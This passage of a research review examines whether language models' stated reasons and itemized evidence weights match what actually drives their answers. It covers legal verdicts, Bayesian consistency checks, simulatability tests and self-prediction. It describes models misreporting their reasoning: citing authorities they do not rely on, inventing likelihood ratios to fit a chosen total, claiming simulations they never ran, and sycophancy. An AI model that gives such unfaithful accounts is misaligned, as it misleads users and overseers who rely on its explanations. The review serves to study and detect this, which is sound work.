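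The study measures how much facts actually change the models' verdicts. The models did explain their verdicts, but Wu quotes the explanations only as examples. If a verdict didn't match its explanation, the model had to produce a new decision, so the remaining explanations will tend to support their verdicts, whatever caused those verdicts.

### Citing a law and depending on it

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether the legal authority that models cite affects their verdicts. They gave seven open models the facts of a case and required them to name the authority behind their verdict. The models named the correct one in 67 to 100% of their answers. The researchers then swapped the authority in the prompt and checked whether the verdict changed. For human rights cases, for example, they first asked whether a state had violated Article 8 of the European Convention,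 on private and family life, and then whether it had violated Article 3, on torture. Six models changed their verdicts in 31 to 59% of these cases. Merely rewording the question changed 14 to 23% of verdicts in the five models also tested that way.

Sadhu and colleagues conclude that whether a model names an authority is a poor guide to whether its verdict depends on that authority. The swap rates are weaker evidence for this than they look, because only half of the 30 cases per model involved a violation of Article 8. If few cases involved torture, a perfect model would answer "no" to both questions in the other half and so change its verdict in only about 50% of all cases. The researchers acknowledge that two authorities can properly lead to the same verdict and consider cases where the correct answers differ the cleaner test.

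In another task, models had to choose the holding of a US case. Replacing the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe" changed at most 22% of answers. But the surrounding text stayed the same, and a careful reader could often choose the same holding from it.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have asked a model how many months each aggravating or mitigating fact added or removed and then checked the figures by editing the facts. Sadhu and colleagues describe a related study, FACET, which edited the facts of US injury lawsuits and checked whether the factors that models credited changed to match. This happened for moderately standard factors but not for the most standard ones. The fraud example comes from a paper in which Chen and colleagues train a model to list the sentencing factors before giving a sentence. Another model grades the list, but the list has no weights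 and the training doesn't check whether the factors affected the sentence.

The 500 edited cases from Kang and colleagues would suit a direct test. The tester would ask the model what sentence it would give if the injury were minor, then show it the edited case and compare both answers with the statutory range.

### Justification and causal explanation

A lawyer might object that such tests rest on a misunderstanding of what legal reasons are for. A judge writes reasons to show that the law supports the outcome, and an appeal court asks whether the argument is sound, not what led the judge to that outcome. On this view, the federal judges who didn't mention sympathy wrote nothing false, because sympathy is not a legal ground for reversing a conviction. Likewise, a model's citation of precedent may mean only that precedent supports its decision.

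This is a reasonable defence of ordinary legal prose. Even so, Posner and Saran doubt that a democracy would accept AI judges whose stated reasons differ from the actual basis for their decisions.

The defence works less well for an itemized account. An entry such as "voluntary surrender: −6 months" could mean that the law provides a six-month reduction, or that this sentence would have been six months longer without the surrender. Both can be true if the model calculates the sentence from a formula. But even someone who intends only the legal claim must still treat similar defendants consistently. If an otherwise identical defendant who didn't surrender gets the same sentence, the first defendant received no credit for surrendering, and the justification fails even as a legal claim. The exception is a case like the one with the 36-month minimum, where another mitigating fact would have kept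 the sentence the same.

The two claims are useful to different readers. If a new forensic report downgrades an injury from serious to minor, an appeal court needs to know that the maximum sentence is now 36 months. The defendant's lawyer may also want to know what sentence the model would have given on the corrected facts. A user can ask for each claim separately, then check the first against the statute and the second by rerunning the model with the corrected report.

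## Whether the stated numbers agree with one another

The tests so far have changed the evidence and rerun the model. A reader can also check whether a model's stated numbers agree with one another, using only a calculator and sometimes a few more questions. This can show that the model's account of how it weighed the evidence is wrong, but it is much less useful for showing that the account is right.

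The simplest check is whether the entries add up to the difference between the two estimates, as they do in the running example. If the model rounds both estimates and all three entries to whole points, rounding alone can put the total off by as much as 2 points.

The check applies only to lists meant to account for the whole change. The leave-one-out effects in that example sum to −1, so a model that reported them correctly would still fail the check. The tester therefore needs to know what the entries mean before adding them up.

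Odds multipliers should be multiplied, not added, and they also have to account for overlapping evidence. Articles A and B each have a multiplier of 2.33 when read alone, but a model that applied both in full would count the same news twice and reach 70%. Once the model has read A, B's multiplier should be close to 1.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) tests this exactly. The prompt states how a set of reports came about and which of them share a source, so the researcher can calculate the correct probability b. If the model answers q, its score is (q − b)², which is how much answering q instead of b worsens the expected Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 or 0). If the correct probability is 50% and the model answers 70% because it counted a shared source twice, its score is 0.04.

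### Prior, likelihood ratio and posterior

Suppose a model starts at 30%, states that an article has a likelihood ratio of 3, and finishes at 45%. By Bayes' rule it should have finished at 56%. The ratio that would take it from 30% to 45% is

(0.45/0.55) / (0.30/0.70) = 1.9

In log odds, the estimate moved by 0.65, which is 59% of the stated weight of 1.10. A ratio of 1.9, a starting estimate of 21%, or a final estimate of 56% would make the numbers agree, so the calculation doesn't show which number is wrong.

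Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, ran this check on six models while studying sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. They asked separately for the probability of an outcome X, its probability given some evidence E, and the probability of E with and without X. From three of these numbers they calculated what the posterior, the probability after the evidence, should be:

P*(X given E) = P(E given X) P(X) / [P(E given X) P(X) + P(E given not X) (1 − P(X))]

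The questions concerned how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether behaviour was acceptable in a particular country. The typical gap (root mean square) between the stated and calculated posteriors ranged from 20 points for GPT-4o-mini to 45 for Mistral 7B, and was 27 for Claude Haiku 4.5. By the same measure, two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 100 would differ by 41 points. The models changed their estimates too much on some questions and too little on others.

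Atwell and colleagues also asked models how many times out of ten they would call a statement true. The gap grew for five of the six models, and for GPT-4o-mini it rose from 20 to 42 points. The researchers point out that this wording requires a model to predict its own behaviour. Coarse answers may also have contributed, because an answer of "0 out of 10" for a likelihood can force the calculated posterior to 0% or 100%.

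One of their results shows that numbers can agree more closely for a bad reason. With five samples per question, GPT-4o-mini had a gap of 25 points. Telling it that the user or a third person expected the outcome reduced the gap to 16, although the calculated posterior did not include that opinion. Where the model had moved too little on the evidence, the opinion moved its estimate closer to the calculated answer.

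A model can also give up its starting estimate too easily. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proposes hypotheses, tests them on data, and pursues those that most change the model's estimates. A February 2026 update reports a small test of GPT-4o, which initially gave a probability of 0.96 that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. Given 25 facts supporting the hypothesis and 25 contradicting it, the model lowered its estimate to 0.51. The researchers conclude that the new estimate reflected only the facts in the prompt, not the model's prior probability of 0.96.

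Their system makes the update explicitly by repeatedly asking the model whether the hypothesis is true, before and after showing it the evidence, and pooling the two sets of answers. In this example the result was 0.74, roughly the average of 0.96 and 0.51.

That isn't clearly the right answer either. If the 50 facts balance exactly, their combined likelihood ratio is 1, and the estimate should stay at 0.96. The fall to 0.51 would be correct if the facts were 23 times as probable when the hypothesis is false as when it is true, and the pooled figure would be correct if they were about 8 times as probable. The system's standard prompt also requests a judgment "based on the available evidence". If the test used that prompt, GPT-4o may have left out its prior because the question seemed to be only about the facts. The test covered only one hypothesis, so the result is more an illustration than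 a finding.

### The Bayesian coherence coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, didn't ask for any numbers. They read the probabilities that models assign to words. In one of their texts, a speaker says "I prefer reading social observers" and names a favourite author, either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. For two options c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x, they calculated

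expected update = ln[P(x given c₁) / P(x given c₂)]

observed update = ln[P(c₁ given x) / P(c₂ given x)] − ln[P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

The expected update is the log of the likelihood ratio, and the observed update is the change in log odds when the remark precedes the author's name. Under Bayes' rule, the two updates are equal. The Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between them, which here covers 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and preceding conversation.

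Among the ten models with tabulated results, the coefficient ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 tested. Larger models did better. Across all the models, the coefficient correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

A correlation ignores scale, so Imran and colleagues also report the slope of observed on expected updates, which should be 1. Every model they tested updated too little, and the slopes in their table range from 0.295 to 0.482. With those slopes, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise an estimate of 30% to between 37% and 42%, instead of to 56%.

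They say the cause is unclear, but they found slopes were lower for less probable evidence sentences. The measure uses the probability of the exact words, so it depends on how well an option fits the phrase "social observers" as well as how well it fits the idea. If differences in phrasing add noise to the expected updates, they also flatten the slope.

The coefficient also depends on word order. It compares texts that name the author first with texts that put the remark first, and people may not write both equally often. A model that predicted human writing perfectly could therefore score below 1.

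None of the models had more than 15 billion parameters, and all were only pre-trained, meaning that they had learned to continue text but had no later training in following instructions or reasoning. The result describes how evidence moved these models' predictions, but it doesn't show whether larger, fully trained models update too little or whether any model can state how far its predictions moved.

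### An event and its negation

If a model gives 60% to an event and 50% to the event not happening, a trader can sell it both bets for $1.10 and pay out exactly $1. Such a set of bets, which guarantees the forecaster a loss, is called a Dutch book. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used this idea to score ten logical checks on one scale. They treated a model's probabilities as prices in a betting market and calculated the largest profit that a trader could guarantee. For an event with probability p and its negation with probability q, the profit is

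−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

Estimates of 50% and 60% add up to 110%, which allows a profit of 0.01, and any profit of 0.01 or more counted as a failure. Estimates of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by 10 points, but they allow a profit of 0.057, because an error of the same size yields more profit near 0% or 100% in this market.

They asked each question separately. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, often failed:

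| Check | What should hold | Failures, market questions | Failures, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | the event and its negation sum to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | rewording the question leaves the estimate unchanged | 56% | 53% |
| Conditional | P(first) × P(second given first) = P(both) | 41% | 66% |
| Expected evidence | the estimate equals the average of what it would be with and without some news, weighted by how likely the news is | 47% | 45% |

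The paraphrase row is a control for the negation row. Rewording a question caused about as many failures as negating it, so the model may have had no special trouble with negation. Sampling noise could explain many failures of both kinds. With the standard deviation of 8 points assumed earlier, if a model averages exactly 50% on both an event and its negation, the two estimates will sum to more than 10 points away from 100% in 38% of single-run pairs.

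The expected-evidence check comes closest to an itemized account. Suppose a model gives an event a 30% chance and a chief executive's resignation a 25% chance, and says that the resignation would raise the event's chance to 50%. Then if the executive doesn't resign, the event's chance must fall to about 23%. If the model would stay at 30% without the resignation, it has misstated at least one of these numbers.

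Among the forecasters Paleka and colleagues tested, those that did worse on the conditional check tended to be less accurate. Failures on that check had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on news questions. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so the relationship reversed on news questions. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which may account for part of the link.

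Later work finds the same problem in other settings. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports that models' stock-market forecasts commonly allow bets that guarantee a profit. The profits are often large, and their size depends strongly on how the researcher asks for the forecasts. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found that models were less confident on logically easier questions 31% of the time. Chain-of-thought prompting made the confidence estimates more useful but did not make them coherent. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Chandak and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasting questions reduced failures on the checks from Paleka and colleagues.

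### The order of the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the same final probability whatever order the evidence comes in, even when the items overlap. In the running example, reading B before A swaps their reading-order effects, but the estimate should still be 47%. If it comes out at 52%, the order itself was worth 5 points, and no entry in the list accounts for them. (Order can properly matter when it carries information, for instance if a later article corrects an earlier one.)

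*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* includes a clean version of this check, placing one piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among neutral filler in a fixed order. In four of the models (counting Qwen3 with and without reasoning as two), the evidence moved the estimate further when it came first. Letting Qwen3 reason reduced this bias by 0.49 decibans (a unit of log odds). For an estimate near 50%, that is about 3 percentage points, which is more than article B's entire listed weight.

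*Elicitation Matters* (2026) compared a language model with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for learning a curve from a few observations. The Gaussian process reached the same final state whatever order the observations came in, but the language model's final state could depend on the order.

### Numbers that a model can see while it writes

A model's stated numbers agree much better when its earlier answers are in the same chat. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for sets of related probabilities, such as those of two rival events, in 30 scenarios. When they asked for each probability in a separate chat, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees a loss) for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When they asked for the whole set in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for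 Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only one scenario allowed a Dutch book for Gemma-4-31B. They suggest that the models have learned the rules and can apply them when the earlier answers are available.

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, found that the order of questions matters even within a chat. They told models that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and one as a nurse, and asked how likely each was to be the doctor. They then said that one of the two had recently performed surgery and asked again. They also asked, either first or last, what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. The models almost always answered 0% for nurses, which implies that the person who operated must be the doctor.

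When Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave those percentages first, all 210 of its final estimates were 100%. When it gave them last, the median estimate was 95%. An estimate of 95% seems more sensible than 100% even though it fails the Bayes check, so the 0% is doubtful.

Current models can also do the arithmetic needed to fit one number to another. Filbry and colleagues invented families of proteins, gave models all the relevant probabilities, and asked them to identify a protein from experimental results. The models' posteriors were nearly exact with reasoning but far from correct without it.

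In a harder version that required simulation, models sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers became accurate once it could run Python code. A model can similarly list likelihood ratios without having used them to calculate its estimate.

### A false list that passes every check

A failed check shows that the stated numbers can't all describe one Bayesian update, but the model may still have reported its behaviour accurately. If a model gives 60% to an event in one chat and 50% to its negation in another, it may be willing to act on both numbers. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) makes a similar point, that a decision-maker can truthfully hold beliefs that break the rules of probability. By contrast, if a model claims that a ratio of 3 moved its estimate from 30% to 45%, at least one of those three numbers misdescribes the update.

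Consistency checks can be very easy to pass. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. Systems that calculate a forecast from stated ratios pass the Bayes check automatically. Paleka and colleagues also built a version of GPT-4o-mini that generates and answers related questions, then adjusts its answers to make them more consistent. It improved on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy.

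Suppose a model reads three articles, D, E and F, that have nothing in common. It reports a starting estimate of 30%, likelihood ratios of 3 for D, 1.5 for E and 0.6 for F, and a final estimate of 54%. The ratios multiply to 2.7, and multiplying the starting odds by 2.7 raises the estimate from 30% to 54%. In percentage points, the changes for D, E and F are +26, +10 and −12, which add up to the total change of 24. The model also gives the negation a probability of 46%, and its final estimate stays at 54% whatever order it reads the articles in.

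The model responds only to E, giving 54% whenever E is in the prompt and 30% otherwise. It arrived at the total first and then wrote ratios that would produce it.

| Article deleted | Estimate the list implies | Estimate the model gives |
|---|---|---|
| none | 54% | 54% |
| D | 28% | 54% |
| E | 44% | 30% |
| F | 66% | 54% |

Deleting D shows that the list is wrong by 26 points, far more than the noise that remains after 32 runs per version. The choice of measure doesn't explain the error, because D has no effect under any of the four measures described earlier. The faithful ratios are 1, 2.7 and 1, which also multiply to 2.7. But so do 2.7, 1 and 1, and any other set in which the model picks two ratios freely and sets the third to give that product. Checking the product therefore can't distinguish the faithful ratios from the others.

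A tester can make the Bayes check more informative by using separate sessions, so that the model can't adjust its numbers to agree. The tester asks for the estimate without the article in one session, the estimate with the article in a second, and the likelihood ratio in a third. The difference between the two estimates then measures the effect of adding the article alone, and the ratio is a stated strength that the model generated with neither estimate in its context.

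Atwell and colleagues came close to this design because they asked for the probabilities separately, but they asked how probable the evidence was, not how far it had moved the model's estimate. To test whether a model can accurately report that shift, the third session would have to ask how much adding the article would change the model's answer.

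## Whether an account predicts answers to changed cases

An account that reveals what moved an estimate should help a reader predict the model's answer to a similar case. Researchers call this property simulatability. The list for articles D, E and F lacked it, because a reader who relied on the list would have badly mispredicted the model's estimate when article D was removed. Researchers can test prose for simulatability as well as lists, because the reader turns the words into a prediction.

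### The gain from reading an explanation

Readers can often guess a model's next answer without any explanation, since two patients who differ only slightly will usually get the same diagnosis. Mayne and colleagues therefore measure a reader's accuracy twice. The reader sees a case, the model's answer to it and a changed case, and predicts the model's answer to the changed case. The reader then makes the same prediction with the model's explanation of its first answer added. The normalized simulatability gain is

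(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the reader's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%, meaning it removed a third of the reader's errors. A gain of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means the reader did better without it.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The models predicted heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, high incomes, employees' departures and customers' responses to a bank's marketing, and made choices in traffic dilemmas. Every answer was one of two options. Five language models served as readers, and the researchers averaged their accuracy. These are some of the results:

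| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% |

All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11% to 37%. Very small models had the smallest gains, but beyond a modest size, gains showed no clear trend, and a model with only 4 billion parameters had the highest. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanation in the final answer helped readers more than the full chain of thought, which was about five times as long.

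The gain varied widely between subjects. It was 43% for diabetes and 6% for the traffic dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made readers considerably worse at predicting its answers (−30%). Between 6 and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, left all five readers with the wrong prediction. In one of these, GPT-5.2 cited a principle of "not taking active measures", which it dropped when the genders were swapped. These figures don't exclude cases that all five readers would have got wrong without the explanation, so they may overstate how often the explanation caused the error.

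Some errors are unavoidable because the models' answers vary. A reader who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have a gain of 78%, compared with 36% from its explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91% and 35%.

### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge

A sensible explanation might help readers predict a model's answers even if another model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet cited low salary, junior position, age and education. In the changed case, the employee had more education and had been at the company longer. All five readers predicted GPT-5.2's new answer correctly from its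 own explanation and incorrectly from Sonnet's.

On average, the models' own explanations did slightly better than borrowed ones in all five families. For the GPT-5 family, the normalized gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. Across the families, borrowed explanations gave 88 to 95% as much gain as the models' own. Another model could therefore have told readers most of what they learned, such as which symptoms usually point to heart disease.

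Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have knowledge of themselves that outside observers lack. But each borrowed explanation was another model's account of its own answer. Sonnet, for example, may have explained its own answer accurately, but it wasn't trying to explain GPT-5.2's. An outsider who had studied GPT-5.2's earlier answers might have explained them as well as GPT-5.2 did.

Part of the gain also came from readers predicting fewer changes that didn't happen. When the model's answer stayed the same, readers wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12 to 20% of the time with one. For the reader gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell from 35.4% to 18.2%. If the models' answers stayed the same in 63% of pairs, this drop would account for all of that reader's 10.9-point improvement. If they stayed the same more often, the explanations made it worse at predicting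 actual changes. An explanation could reduce wrongly predicted changes merely by sounding firm.

Stronger readers gain less from explanations. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalized gain of 23%, while Qwen3-32B's rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, a gain of 34%. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found the same pattern with general-knowledge questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Explanations raised a weaker reader's accuracy by about 31 points on average and a stronger reader's by about 15. They also helped human readers, who had to predict a "robot's" answers.

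### One changed fact or several

Hong and Roth also found that the size of the gain depends on how the tester changes the question. Replacing a key term with a related one gave the weaker reader some of its largest gains. Changing "some" to "all", or the reverse, was among the best choices for the stronger reader. A gain measured on one set of changes may therefore not carry over to another.

Mayne and colleagues argue against changing only one feature at a time, which Matton and colleagues did with medical concepts. A model may treat chest pain as alarming only in older patients. An explanation should convey such combinations, but changing one feature at a time doesn't test whether it does. When Mayne and colleagues applied Matton and colleagues' method to breast cancer cases, some of the results also made no medical sense. Mayne and colleagues' own pairs of real records differed in at most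 two features.

Answers to more distant cases can depend on information the explanation doesn't give. If a model's explanation says that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea, predicting whether the model will answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill requires knowing what weight it would give for a dollar bill. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, the gain fell as the cases in a pair moved further apart.

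The argument for changing several features at once is sound for a general explanation, but an itemized account also contains a claim about each item. If age and cholesterol both change and the prediction fails, the tester can't tell which entry was wrong. Two wrong entries can also produce a correct prediction, for example if the account overstates the effect of age by 10 points and understates that of cholesterol by 10. A tester can change one feature at a time to check each entry, and several together to check how the entries combine.

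### Predicting the number instead of the answer

A yes-or-no prediction can be right even if the weights behind it are far off. In the running example, the client buys when the forecast reaches 50%. One reader uses the model's list and subtracts the deleted article's weight. Another has no list and expects the estimate to stay at 47%.

| Article deleted | Model's new estimate | Prediction from the list | Prediction of no change |
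|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 27% | 47% |
| B | 45% | 45% | 47% |
| C | 52% | 52% | 47% |
| Average error | | 6 points | 3 points |

The reader with the list correctly predicts whether the forecast reaches 50% in all three cases, and the other reader does so in two. By the yes-or-no measure, the list has a perfect normalized gain of 100%. The numerical version is

1 − (average error with the list / average error without it)

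This gives 1 − 6/3, or −100%. A single entry in the list doubled the reader's error. If the list had also included the fact that B repeats A's news, a careful reader would have expected a much smaller fall after A was removed, so accounts that include overlap score higher on this measure.

Predicting the new estimate by subtracting the stated weight tests only the stated figures, whereas a language model asked to make the prediction might notice that 20 points looks excessive and correct it. A useful control is to give that model the same list with the weights shuffled among the articles. If its predictions are just as good, the sizes of the weights didn't help it.

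As in a removal test, the tester should compare each prediction with the average of several runs, since a prediction that matches the average exactly could still miss a single run by several points.

### Asking for the smallest change that flips a decision

A model can also be used in place of the reader to predict its own answers. If it could accurately predict how each piece of evidence affects its estimates, it could work out the smallest change that would reverse a decision. For example, the client who didn't buy at 47% would have bought if article C had been missing.

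In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for such changes. In one task, the models used a house's area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to decide whether it cost more than $1.5 million. The dataset had only 1,600 possible houses, so the researchers could get a model's answer for each one and find the most similar house for which the model's decision was reversed. The other two tasks concerned income and heart disease.

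When asked only for a change that would reverse the decision, the models nearly always found one, but it was usually much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time. When it had to turn a cheaper house into one above the threshold, it chose the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet and four floors, 46% of the time. We can learn almost nothing from such an answer about the smallest change that would reverse the model's decision.

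When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models tended to change too little. On the income task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found the exact smallest change 15% of the time, and no model did so more than 32% of the time on any task.

Random variation doesn't explain these failures. The researchers reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its failed changes failed under every wording. However, the success rate treats a change that falls one year of age short the same as one that falls twenty years short, so models with roughly correct weights could fail often.

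Larger models may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on classifying sentiment and judging whether one sentence follows from another. According to Arunkumar V's summary in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), the larger models' changes were less often ineffective or excessive.

### What a model would have decided without a fact

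To give a leave-one-out weight, a model has to predict what it would have answered without one piece of the evidence. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this with 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. They wrote versions of each decision that included the person's race and gender, and a "blinded" version that included neither. They measured each answer as the log odds of "yes" against "no".

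| Average distance from the blinded answer, in log odds | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender given, no further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Told to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Told to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Shown the blinded version too, and told to answer only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |

When asked what they would have decided without the information, both models gave answers that were further from their actual decisions without it than if they had ignored the request.

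The experiment had no control with an irrelevant instruction of similar length, so some of the extra distance may come from adding any instruction at all. Large shifts in log odds can also leave a decision unchanged. For example, a drop of 3.85 in log odds lowers a probability from 99.9% to about 95.5%, which is still a clear "yes". The models also answered in one word, without reasoning first.

The researchers then let the models send a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When asked what they would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender, Qwen used this tool 8% of the time and GPT-4.1 used it 35% of the time. When the researchers supplied a blinded copy's answer directly, both models mostly adopted it. A forecasting system could run the same kind of removal test on itself by asking a copy that hasn't seen article A for an estimate, then list the measured effect instead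 of a guess.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with other kinds of changed input. In *Do LLMs Behave as Claimed?*, they asked models how they would respond to an altered input, then altered the input and compared the models' responses with their predictions. Most of the models did well on the original tasks but struggled to predict their responses to the altered input.

### True reasons that leave the outcome unchanged

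An explanation can give a true reason and still lead a reader to the wrong prediction. In one of Arunkumar V's examples, a family applies for public housing in the United States with assets above the $100,000 limit and a home suitable to live in, either of which disqualifies it. A model's explanation attributes the rejection to the family's assets. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the home will still disqualify it.

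This is an extreme case of the problem with articles A and B. Each fact has a leave-one-out effect of zero because the other is enough for a refusal. Arunkumar V studied seven sets of rules for computer access and public benefits. In six of them, 95 to 100% of the refusals with several reasons would have remained after fixing any single reason.

He then collected explanations from 20 models and checked whether changing the facts they cited could reverse the refusal. When several reasons applied, knowing whether an explanation named a true reason predicted no better than chance whether it would pass this check. The best models passed in 92 to 99% of such refusals, and small open ones in 23 to 70%. When there were four or more reasons, the best models averaged 84%. Asking for every rule behind the refusal raised the pass rates of all 14 open models that had passed less than 90% of the time.

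Asking about the outcome also helped GPT-6 Luna judge the explanations. Its ratings barely separated useful explanations from useless ones when it was asked whether the reasons were correct. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, it rated a useful explanation above a useless one 97% of the time.

These refusals came from fixed rules, so the study doesn't test whether models can explain their own decisions. But it shows why knowing a true reason for a refusal isn't enough to predict the effect of a change.

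### Trained predictors

Two other projects test how well an observer can predict a model's sensitivity, with or without its explanation. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained a "Behavior Forecaster" that reads the prompt, chain of thought and answer from a single run. It predicts how much removing each part of the prompt would lower the chance of the same answer. If the target model gives an answer in all ten runs with the full prompt, but in only four of ten without a certain sentence, the correct prediction for that sentence is 0.6.

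The forecaster starts as a copy of the target model and learns from many such removals on maths problems, factual claims and logic puzzles. When the target was Qwen3.5-2B, the forecaster's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the measured effects, compared with 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.42 for GPT-5.4 given the same runs. Another target model, OLMo-3-7B, did much worse than either outside model when given its own run.

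Levy and colleagues' statement that removing the chain of thought hurts the forecaster substantially holds for predicting whether a rerun would give the same answer. For predicting the effects of removing text from OLMo's prompts, the correlation fell only from 0.723 to 0.714. The forecaster had learned to identify, mostly from the prompt and the answer, which parts of a prompt affect OLMo's answer. A model's own list of weights should predict these effects better than such a forecaster before anyone concludes that the model has special knowledge of its sensitivities. Without training on the type of problem being tested, the forecaster was weaker, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.65.

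The second project, CHIVE, is the method behind *Would this change your answer?* and looks for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads 30 responses to each prompt, picks out something odd, and edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range for its output in 26 of 30 responses. The input names caused the mistake. When the investigator changed them to a and b, only 1 of 30 responses gave the wrong range.

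These experiments are a harder test of explanations than medical records are. Readers saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and judged whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. From the conversation alone, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked an edit that changed Gemma's behaviour above one that didn't about 81% of the time. Adding the model's own explanation did not improve predictions for either of the two Qwen models tested this way, across five readers of different strengths. Training the Qwen models on the investigators' explanations improved weak readers' predictions but made strong readers' predictions worse, because the trained models described effects confidently but often wrongly.

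Training on direct questions worked better. After training on tens of thousands of yes-or-no questions about how edits had affected them, both Qwen models predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Opus 4.8. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on each other's behaviour as well as their own, neither predicted itself better than the other model did. The training seems to have taught facts about how a model behaves, which any model could learn. The same may be true of the trained-in weights that models reported in Plunkett and colleagues' study.

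*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since used CHIVE to produce training data for Qwen3.6-27B. The data record how many of ten responses showed a behaviour before and after each edit. Training on these rates could also teach a model to predict how much an edit changes the behaviour's frequency, which the yes-or-no questions don't require.

### Why explanations can help prediction but fail removal tests

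Mayne and colleagues found that explanations remove up to a third of readers' errors. But Zhou and colleagues found that frontier models were close to chance at naming the added information that had changed their answers. In Shen's study, deleting the passages that models quoted had only slightly more effect than deleting random ones. These results can all be right because the tests measure different things.

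Knowing a model's general approach to heart disease cases, such as that it gives substantial weight to chest pain during exercise, is enough to predict its answers in many similar cases. Another model's explanation conveys most of this information. A model could describe its general approach well and still omit a specific influence, such as a user's suggested answer, which a removal test can isolate.

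The choice of cases has the same effect. The patient records had few features, all stated in the prompt and most plainly relevant. CHIVE selects for unexpected behaviour, so the obvious explanation is more likely to be wrong. CHIVE suggests that this difference may explain why it found no benefit from explanations when Mayne and colleagues did. A forecast based on news articles resembles both, because it uses few articles but each contains many details that could have an unexpected effect.

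Even with GPT-5.2's explanations, readers mispredicted 18% of its answers, and they only had to predict yes or no. A client adjusting a forecast after a retraction needs to know how many points to change it by. The tester can use the deletions from the removal test to check both kinds of prediction, by giving readers the list, having them predict the estimate without each article, and scoring their predictions against the existing reruns.

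## Estimates computed directly from the itemized account

The language models tested so far wrote their estimates and their lists by the same procedure, and nothing forced the two to agree. When models grade texts, some score each text on several criteria and also give an overall verdict, which may be only weakly related to those scores. According to *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), a formula fitted to the criterion scores explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only 10% for a DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters.

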